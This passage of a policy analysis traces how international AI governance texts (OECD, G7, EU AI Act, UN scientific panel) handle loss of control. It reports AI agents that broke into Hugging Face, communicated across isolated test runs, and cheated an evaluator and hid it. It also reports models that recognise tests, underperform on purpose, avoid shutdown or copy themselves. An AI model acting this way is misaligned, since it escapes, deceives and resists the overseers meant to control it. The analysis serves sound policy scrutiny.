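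This objection is serious, especially for loss of control, because experts disagree about whether the danger is real. But a panel can set out the competing views, as the International AI Safety Report does, rather than produce a single answer. That is still useful to a government with no AI experts of its own.

### What states did not take up

The advisory body made seven proposals in its final report. The Compact includes two of them more or less as proposed.

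| Advisory body's proposal | What states agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | A panel |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | A dialogue, with no fixed frequency |
| Exchange for AI standards | A call for standards bodies to work together |
| Network of centres for training and computing power | Partnerships and use of existing bodies |
| Global fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary funding |
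| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for plans for an office covering all digital technology |

Timing explains some of the difference. The advisory body launched its final report on 19 September, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. Diplomats had already been negotiating the Compact for months, and leaders adopted it three days later. The negotiators knew the interim report, but it had proposed functions for institutions without specifying their form.

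Most of the omitted proposals concern development and would have done little about loss of control. One exception is the standards exchange, which would have kept a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems. The advisory body had complained that standards bodies did not even agree on what "safety" meant. The proposed AI office could also have helped, since one of its suggested early tasks was to support talks on risk thresholds and safety frameworks, which ministers in Seoul had promised to work on.

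The advisory body wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their capacity to respond. The Compact commits to a dialogue but not to this exchange. This is its most relevant omission, because a system that its operators could not stop might well qualify as such an incident. The Compact also left the panel's size, membership and working methods open, and the General Assembly settled them eleven months later.

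## 2023–2026: the revised OECD principles, the G7 code and European law

While the UN General Assembly adopted texts that left out loss of control, some smaller groups of governments included it in theirs. In October 2023 the G7 asked developers to watch for models that copy themselves, and in May 2024 the OECD added a clause on overriding AI systems to its principles. The European Union went furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, and a code of practice names loss of control as one of them. The Council of Europe also adopted an AI treaty in May 2024, but limited it to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

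### The OECD's override clause

OECD ministers revised the 2019 principles on 3 May 2024. Giardini and Fritz counted three new provisions in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (2024). Two deal with false information, and the third, in principle 1.4, deals with stopping or repairing an AI system. The table compares principle 1.4 in the OECD's original *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) with the current version.

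| Subject | May 2019 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Systems should work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, with security risks added |
| Stopping a system | Nothing | Mechanisms "as appropriate" to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" |
| False information | Nothing | Mechanisms to protect the integrity of information, where technically feasible |
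| Traceability | AI actors should keep data, processes and decisions traceable | Moved to principle 1.5, on accountability |
| Risk management | AI actors should manage risks at every stage | Moved to principle 1.5 |

The override clause in principle 1.4 came out of the Bletchley summit. In a review prepared for ministers in April 2024, the OECD (2024) suggested that the principle could call for ways to override, repair or decommission a system, citing discussions at Bletchley about "humans losing control over AI systems" and the summits then planned in Korea and France.

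The principles that ministers adopted include the mechanism but not the reason for it. They do not mention loss of control, so someone who reads only the adopted text cannot tell what kind of failure the drafters had in mind. A blog post on the OECD's site, *Evolving with innovation*, describes the updated principles as addressing "tangible AI risks" such as privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post gives its authors' views, not the organisation's, but it is hard to reconcile with the review.

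There is little sign that governments in general were pressing for the clause. For its review, the OECD surveyed the countries that had signed up to the principles. Only seven respondents answered the question about the top risks of generative AI, and cybersecurity and disinformation ranked highest. The alignment of AI systems with human values was listed among the policy priorities, behind governance and responsible use.

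"Undesired behaviour" is the most useful phrase in the clause. It applies even if no user is malicious and no harm has occurred, so it would cover an agent that had started deleting its own logs. But it doesn't specify who must find the behaviour undesirable, so it could also cover a system that refuses an illegal order from its owner.

The clause treats an AI system much like an ordinary machine, which someone can switch off when they notice a fault and then repair or scrap. An AI system, however, could hide the fault or leave a working copy of itself elsewhere. The word "ensure" partly addresses this, because a shutdown procedure that a system can get round does not meet that requirement. But the principle does not call for tests of whether the procedure works against a system that resists it, and decommissioning one copy of a model does not affect the others.

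"As appropriate" leaves open which systems need such a mechanism. Some flexibility makes sense, since a spam filter does not need an emergency procedure, but the principle gives no criterion that would stop a frontier developer from claiming the same exemption. "As needed" leaves open who decides when to use the mechanism, and an operator that loses money during downtime has a reason to wait.

The override clause also does not assign responsibility to anyone. The traceability and risk-management duties fall on "AI actors", whereas the override clause provides only that mechanisms "should be in place". The OECD's background note to the current text describes overriding systems "by human interaction", but the principle itself omits those words. Under the adopted wording, one AI system could be in charge of stopping another. The supervising system might act faster than a person, but someone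 would then need a way to stop it as well.

The OECD's web page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* offers governments little guidance. It reproduces the new clause, but the explanation below it still covers traceability and risk management, which have both moved to principle 1.5. As of September 2026, the OECD's official text listed no revision after May 2024. The next report on the principles is due by May 2029.

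### Incidents and near misses

The OECD's later work on AI incidents could show whether override mechanisms fail in practice. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from the press. In December 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, approved the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). The framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws.

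The OECD's definitions also include events that have not yet hurt anyone. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a serious AI hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of a system "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". An agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage could qualify. This matters because governments would much rather learn about loss of control from near misses than from an actual case. But a monitor that relies on press reports cannot record an escape that a company keeps secret.

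It is also unclear what should happen after a report. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when a country should involve other countries in its response to an AI incident.

### The G7 code and self-replicating models

According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7 leaders agreed their code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out 11 voluntary actions for developers. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's life, with tests in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release.

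The G7 code lists risks that developers should test for, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The G7 did not explain the concern, but it is presumably that people who want to switch off a model that has copied itself must find every copy, and that a model that trains other models might pass its faults on to them, much as the EU expert group had imagined in its 2018 footnote. The list also includes systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city".

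This was more specific than anything governments signed at Bletchley two days later, but the duty attached to it is weak. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", and the code sets no point at which they should stop. Under a separate passage, they should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It is unusual in covering development as well as release, but each company judges for itself which risks are substantial. The code has no override clause.

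The code's provision on sharing information also has a small gap. Developers should tell one another and governments about "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and about attempts "by AI actors" to get round safeguards. In the OECD principles, on which the code builds, AI actors are people and organisations. The wording on attempts therefore covers a hacker who disables a model's safeguards, but not a model that gets round them without help. The model's ability to do so might still count as an unintended capability.

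### What companies report about control

In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7 code, in which organisations answer questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. By late November 2025 it had 24 reports, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Eighteen of the organisations were large enterprises, but three had fewer than ten employees, and one of the earliest reports came from a preparatory school. To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD principles, which excludes China's leading developers.

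The first version of the framework has 39 questions, on topics from watermarks to digital literacy. None covers whether a model can copy itself or whether anyone has tested its shutdown procedure. A company can therefore answer every question without addressing the part of the code most closely related to loss of control.

Three of the leading developers handled the subject quite differently:

- Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists "self-proliferation" among the risks for which it tests its models. The company also sets capability thresholds for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Above those thresholds, automated monitoring "may be applied".
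- OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a risk category called "system oversight and control", but defines it as poor human procedures and "unclear escalation paths". Elsewhere the company reports testing for model autonomy, and cites outside tests of whether its o1 model would scheme.
- Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly directs readers to the company's own website, and has no direct statement on loss of control.

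The brevity of Anthropic's report shows how little the framework requires anyone to put in one place. It is not evidence that the company does less. A government official could not learn from the three reports which of the companies had shown that it could stop its own models.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* had analysed 20 reports by September 2025. It found that developers of highly capable models used capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards, but only a few organisations were exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits to a failed test would look worse than one that never ran it. But honest and evasive reports are hard to tell apart without comparison or outside checks. Bogen and colleagues concluded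 that the framework needed better verification and a more clearly defined readership.

The OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version of its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in May 2026, and more than 50 companies pledged to complete it. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and the OECD says it keeps pace with AI agents. Reports received by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next analysis, according to the framework's page. The new version should bring in many more organisations, but few of them will build models capable of copying themselves.

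Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noted that companies cited EU legislation in the first reports as an influence on how they governed AI. The reports, made under a voluntary framework, therefore partly reflected the effects of binding law.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law was the first international treaty on AI open to countries worldwide. The organisation's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. They adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

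The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI. Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI risks, judged by their impact on those three values. The measures must account for the severity and likelihood of impacts, continue throughout a system's life, and include testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

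The convention never mentions loss of control, but a government could fairly easily address it under Article 16. An AI system that nobody can stop might kill people, which would engage the right to life, and the article's reference to severity would justify strict measures even if the probability were low. The convention's definition of AI also allows this reading. According to the OECD's 2024 review, both the convention and the EU AI Act adopted the OECD's revised definition, which no longer assumes that people set a system's objectives.

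The convention does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An accident during internal testing might therefore fall outside the treaty until somebody could show that the test endangered people's rights. A party may apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks from their activities by other means.

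Checks are mostly national. Each party must have an effective oversight mechanism and report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems but cannot inspect developers.

The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention enters into force only three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

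### How Bletchley's phrase entered EU law

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission had proposed it in 2021 mainly as a law on particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules impose extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

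Recital 110 mentions control, although the definition does not. Recitals explain the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 110 says that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration.

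The same sentence follows the G7 code almost item by item, including the self-replicating models and the chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Much of the G7 list had already appeared in voluntary commitments that American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, so wording from a company pledge reached European law within a year. None of the earlier texts was binding, and Bletchley's phrase was vague, but EU legislators could use them as evidence that other governments already recognised the risk.

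The Act also has an override clause, Article 14, which requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to allow a human overseer to interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The EU expert group had asked companies in 2019 whether they had one. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. These rules cover systems based on their use, so a frontier model does not come under Article 14 merely because it is capable.

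### Loss of control as a named risk

The Act leaves the details of systemic risk to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four specified risks for each covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

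The code lists possible sources of loss of control, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. Under the code, developers should consider both a model's capabilities and its propensities, a distinction ministers had drawn in Seoul.

For a company that has signed the code, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. **Notification.** The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will.
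2. **A safety framework.** The company describes how it will manage systemic risk. It defines tiers of risk, based at least on what a model can do, and decides what level is acceptable.
3. **Assessment.** It tests the model and estimates the risk. For loss of control, this could include giving an agent a task and checking whether it evades monitoring along the way.
4. **A decision.** The company goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.
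5. **A model report.** It sends the Commission's AI Office its results and its reasons for going ahead, normally before release. Independent evaluators should also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
6. **Monitoring.** The company watches for problems after release and reports serious incidents.

The Act requires companies, whether or not they have signed the code, to test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code defines that phrase with deadlines that run from when the company learns its model was involved.

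| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

While an incident continues, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report follows within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

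The five-day deadline most clearly reflects loss of control, because a model that copies its weights (the numbers that make it work) to another computer has in effect copied itself. But none of the deadlines would apply if a model ignored a shutdown command for an hour and then stopped, with no injury, damage or breach. The OECD's idea of a serious hazard would cover such a case better.

Another weakness is that the company sets its own risk tiers, as under the Seoul commitments. The AI Office can challenge them, but it starts from the company's account of what is acceptable. As with other assessments, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Under the code, evaluators should try to draw out a model's full capabilities and consider whether it is deliberately underperforming, but nobody can reliably rule that out.

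### The rules in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

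As the 2026 deadline approached, all of these companies except Microsoft published or updated safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who made the decisions. These shortcomings affect the decision step in the code, because a company that has set no threshold can always conclude that a model's risk is acceptable.

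The Hugging Face incident happened just before enforcement began. An intrusion into another company's systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would require a first report within five days if the Act covered the models involved. But the Act regulates providers that place models on the EU market, so it is debatable whether it covers a model that a company has so far used only internally.

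For models the AI Act covers, the Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no other body discussed so far can do. However, a recall removes a model only from the European market, and it depends on the company being able to carry it out.

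## 2025–2026: the UN scientific panel

World leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI, but they did not decide who would sit on it or how it would work. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the panel, set those terms. Governments adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the Assembly's record. Just over a year later, the panel published a brief on loss of control, the first UN text discussed here to be devoted entirely to that subject.

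### How the panel works

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in an annual report, and in shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary. They have no mandate to inspect companies. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution set up.

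Resolution 79/325 does not mention loss of control or any other specific danger from AI. It lists seven topics for the Dialogue, ranging from open-source software to human rights. The closest to loss of control are safe and trustworthy systems and "robust human oversight". The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both the panel and the Dialogue. It therefore left the panel's members to decide whether to write about loss of control.

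The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may report that nobody can reliably stop a certain kind of agent, but it should not tell governments to ban that agent. This distinction is hard to maintain. In its first report, the panel wrote that agentic AI "demands action", so that society does not build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Read literally, that is advice not to build such systems, though it only just stays within the rule by not specifying which systems it means or who should not build them.

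The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and propose a complete list of members to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). António Guterres announced his choices on 4 February 2026 (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*). China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, as Leila Minkara of the UN information centre in Washington notes. One of them, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, also served on the EU expert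 group that cut its passage on long-term risks in 2019.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February, but this time the United States insisted on a vote, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Ukraine objected to the Russian member's reported links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

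No speaker in the UN's account of the meeting raised loss of control, with the possible exception of the Spanish delegate, who quoted his prime minister as saying, "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable."

Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the panel's basic difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that account for political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence for their work to be credible. Loss of control is an awkward subject for such a body because experts and governments are both divided on it.

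### Control in the Preliminary Report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings (they presumably meant "unanimous"), and none of them has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 40 members agree with any particular sentence on loss of control.

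The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and in some cases they already have not. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel's fullest argument about loss of control is in section 2.6, on agents. The panel judged that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. AI's growing role in AI research makes the problem worse. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks.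 The panel called such results a floor because systems had improved since the tests. Some forecasters expect progress to speed up as AI helps to build better AI. The panel added that systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

Testing may not reveal the danger, partly because some models recognise when they are being tested. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

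The evidence behind these claims is uneven. The panel cites no source in its paragraph on the growing risk of losing control. For models that lie to avoid shutdown, it cites a 2024 survey of AI deception. For the lack of reliable control methods, it cites a paper on "corrigibility" (accepting correction from one's makers) from 2015, before today's language models existed. The claim may still be right, and a problem that researchers described in 2015 and still have not solved is probably a hard one. But a sceptical government could easily dismiss a warning backed by so little recent research. The panel gives better evidence that models recognise tests, including experiments published in 2025.

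The passages on loss of control also omit the disagreement among experts, although the panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. Bengio's other project, the International AI Safety Report, had set out that disagreement five months earlier. The panel's list of seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions includes labour markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not loss of control.

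### The space given to other subjects

The *Preliminary Report* has eight headline findings. Four concern who builds AI, who benefits from it and what countries need to use it. One is about agents, and the other three are about measurement, disinformation and human rights. The report then presents findings in seven subject areas, and none of these areas is devoted to control.

| Section | Main subjects | What it includes on control |
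|---|---|---|
| 2.6: agents | Cybersecurity, AI research, influence operations, human oversight | The risk of losing control, as the first of nine items, with supporting points on AI research and oversight |
| 3.4: security and environment | Hacking, synthetic media, energy and water use, the global South | Two of six key points: a list of alignment risks, and a statement that keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem |
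| 3.6: culture and children | Languages, child sexual abuse material, companion chatbots, mental health | Nothing |
| 3.7: governance | Evaluation, national capacity, policy instruments, open-source models | A clause on the lack of reliable control methods, next to points on agents and oversight |

Much of the panel's material on rights and culture is more concrete than its evidence on loss of control, which came largely from laboratories. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel also describes the death of a 14-year-old boy after an intense relationship with a chatbot. A body mandated to assess evidence can reasonably give more space to harms that have already happened,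 but this tends to leave too little for a danger whose worst form would happen only once.

The co-chairs expressed the same range of concerns at the launch. Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, was more worried about who controlled the technology, and said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, is closer to Bengio's.

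The panel planned to follow the report with briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The list was open-ended but did not name loss of control. Hugging Face then disclosed that a person or an AI had broken into its systems.

### The incident and the first brief

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, and cheated an evaluator, then tried to conceal the cheating. The activity began in May 2026, but the core of the attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging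 Face* (2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, emphasised that many instances of a model had shared what they found, rather than a single rogue agent acting alone.

The panel published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief relied on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research.

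Bengio argued that his three conditions for loss of control had all been met in a real system rather than a laboratory. The agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The last two are hard to dispute, since the agents did get out. Whether the first was met depends on how one explains their behaviour. The panel pointed to training, particularly reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. OpenAI's boat-racing agent had hacked its reward in 2016 by driving in circles, but the agents of 2026 could do far more damage with the same kind of shortcut.

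The panel described the incident as a warning about "one possible route" to a loss of control, rather than as a loss of control itself. This caution seems right, because the panel's definition requires that people be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Nobody constrained these agents for weeks, but people may have been unable to do so, or they may not have been watching closely enough to try. The activity stopped once people intervened.

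*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, gives two lessons drawn by the panel's members. The "immediate lesson" was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The "more insidious and grave concern" was that today's training methods can produce agents that develop their own goals, break safety rules they know about and cover up what they have done. Better network security would address the first problem but might not work against agents that can understand a safeguard and plan around it.

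The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It also did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, since stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. That position is sensible given the evidence, but it gives a finance ministry little help in deciding how much to spend on the problem.

### The options in the brief

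In keeping with its mandate, the panel reviewed options instead of recommending any. Most come from industries that already manage dangerous systems, such as aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity:

- **Incident reporting.** No single company or country sees enough failures to recognise every emerging pattern, so there is a case for pooling reports.
- **Independent scrutiny.** People outside the company would examine the system and what went wrong with it.
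- **Layered safeguards.** Because neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, developers would combine several protections so that one failure does not lead to disaster. Engineers call this defence in depth.
- **Liability and insurance.** Companies would bear some of the costs of unsafe activity, and insurers would have a reason to encourage precautions.

Incident reporting may be the easiest measure for governments to agree on, and existing law does not fully cover it. Küsters concluded that the Hugging Face incident probably fell outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

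Layered safeguards are harder to assess. They work well when the layers fail independently, as when a pilot misses a warning light but the co-pilot notices it. But an agent looking for a way through might defeat several layers for the same reason. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, acknowledged that practices from other sectors "may not be enough" and called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it.

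### Corporate failure or misaligned model?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson published their criticism of the brief on 6 October. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a scientific panel, so she was not opposed to having one.

They asked why the panel had chosen this incident for its first brief, and why it treated the case as a problem of agents at all. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do", and the case was a familiar failure of secure design and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. They argued that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. Calling this misalignment, they said, moves the blame from the company to the model and flatters the company, because startling machine behaviour makes its product sound powerful.

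The panel did address corporate failure, contrary to the strong version of this criticism. Its members put the neglect of basic cybersecurity first among their lessons. In the brief's note on terminology, which Tucker and colleagues quote, the members attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". They also described civil liability as "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible".

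A weaker version of the argument, about emphasis, is more convincing. The panel mentioned the security failures and then moved on to what it considered the more serious problem. Tucker and colleagues found that the brief concentrates on alignment, technical controls and the agents' activity, even after endorsing a broader approach. The press release similarly refers to "AI loss of control" in its title and mentions only in the main text that somebody had neglected basic security.

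The panel's reservations about liability also apply less to this incident than to future ones. The brief lists three difficulties: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. But in this incident it was clear whose agents had caused the damage. A company that overlooks basic cybersecurity would struggle to show that it took reasonable care, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI couldn't cover the losses. The difficulties would be serious if, for example, agents from several companies together brought down a power grid.

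The two sides disagree less about the cause of the incident than they appear to. A system that does what its training rewarded instead of what its developers intended is a standard example of misalignment, so the critics' account of harmful shortcuts fairly describes how misalignment happens, while also naming the responsible company. The break-in resulted from both OpenAI's weak security and the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The weak security would have done no harm that summer without that tendency, and the agents might have tried to get out and failed if OpenAI had secured its network properly. A company can probably fix its network sooner than it can fix the tendency, which is a good reason to start there, but the next company that deploys the model would still face the tendency.

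Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the brief's language is stronger. They object that it treats the agents' written reasoning as evidence of their motives, for instance when it says agents willingly made a "sacrifice" for the group. They argue that such text is a plausible continuation of the training data and the context, and is not evidence of intention. The panel's main argument does not depend on these motives, because investigators can establish from records that agents bypassed a restriction or cheated an evaluator, so the passages on motive mostly made the brief easier to criticize.

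According to Fortune, OpenAI has said that it now looks much more closely at its agents' "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and at the tools they use and the actions they take. The dispute matters in practice because reading that text is a weaker safeguard if it is a poor guide to why an agent acts. Küsters raised a different doubt, that detecting a problem in one agent's reasoning is much easier than raising an alarm in time across millions of runs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* had called reading a model's chain of thought promising, but only if the written reasoning is faithful to what the model does.

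### Who pays for the panel

On 25 September, four days after the brief came out, the British newspaper *Byline Times* published an investigation into the panel's funding. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

When the General Assembly set up the panel, it asked the Secretary-General to support the work "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. In the *Preliminary Report*, the panel's secretariat thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The secretariat states that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

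Resolution 79/325 has stricter rules for panel members than for donors. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and for as long as they serve, although the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Financial contributions must be public, but no rule excludes donors with a stake in a company the panel assesses.

According to the press release for the brief, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, the findings need no UN review or approval, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These arrangements protect the text from UN officials but do little about a conflict of interest that comes from a donor or a panel member.

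A financial tie is not evidence that anyone changed a finding, and it is unclear which way this one would have pushed. An investor in OpenAI would hardly have wanted the UN's experts to announce that basic security practices had been overlooked, but might have welcomed the rest of the brief if Tucker and colleagues are right that talk of uncontrollable agents helps to advertise them. Publishing the members' disclosures and the working rules that the United Kingdom had asked for in February would let outsiders judge for themselves.

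### The second brief

The panel issued the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised updates. At the end of September, its page still listed only the original. Its second brief, in late November, covered national AI capacity, which China had urged the panel to prioritise. That brief came out just before a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, hosted by Barbados and the UN.

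The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), does not mention loss of control. Its main finding is that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, by using existing systems, adapting openly available models or developing narrower ones for particular tasks. It also reports that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a country that tests a model only in English may overestimate how safe it is.

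According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel also called for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during their deployment, and concluded that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" by taking other routes to AI capacity. A clinic that uses a narrow system to screen for eye disease, for example, does not have to worry about that system escaping its operators. But a country cannot avoid the effects of other people's agents by declining to build its own. Hugging Face was not running the tests that led to the break-in, and the panel had warned in September that AI failures can cross national borders.

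A country that runs its own copy of an openly available model does not depend on a foreign company that could revoke access. But for the same reason, as the panel noted in July, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

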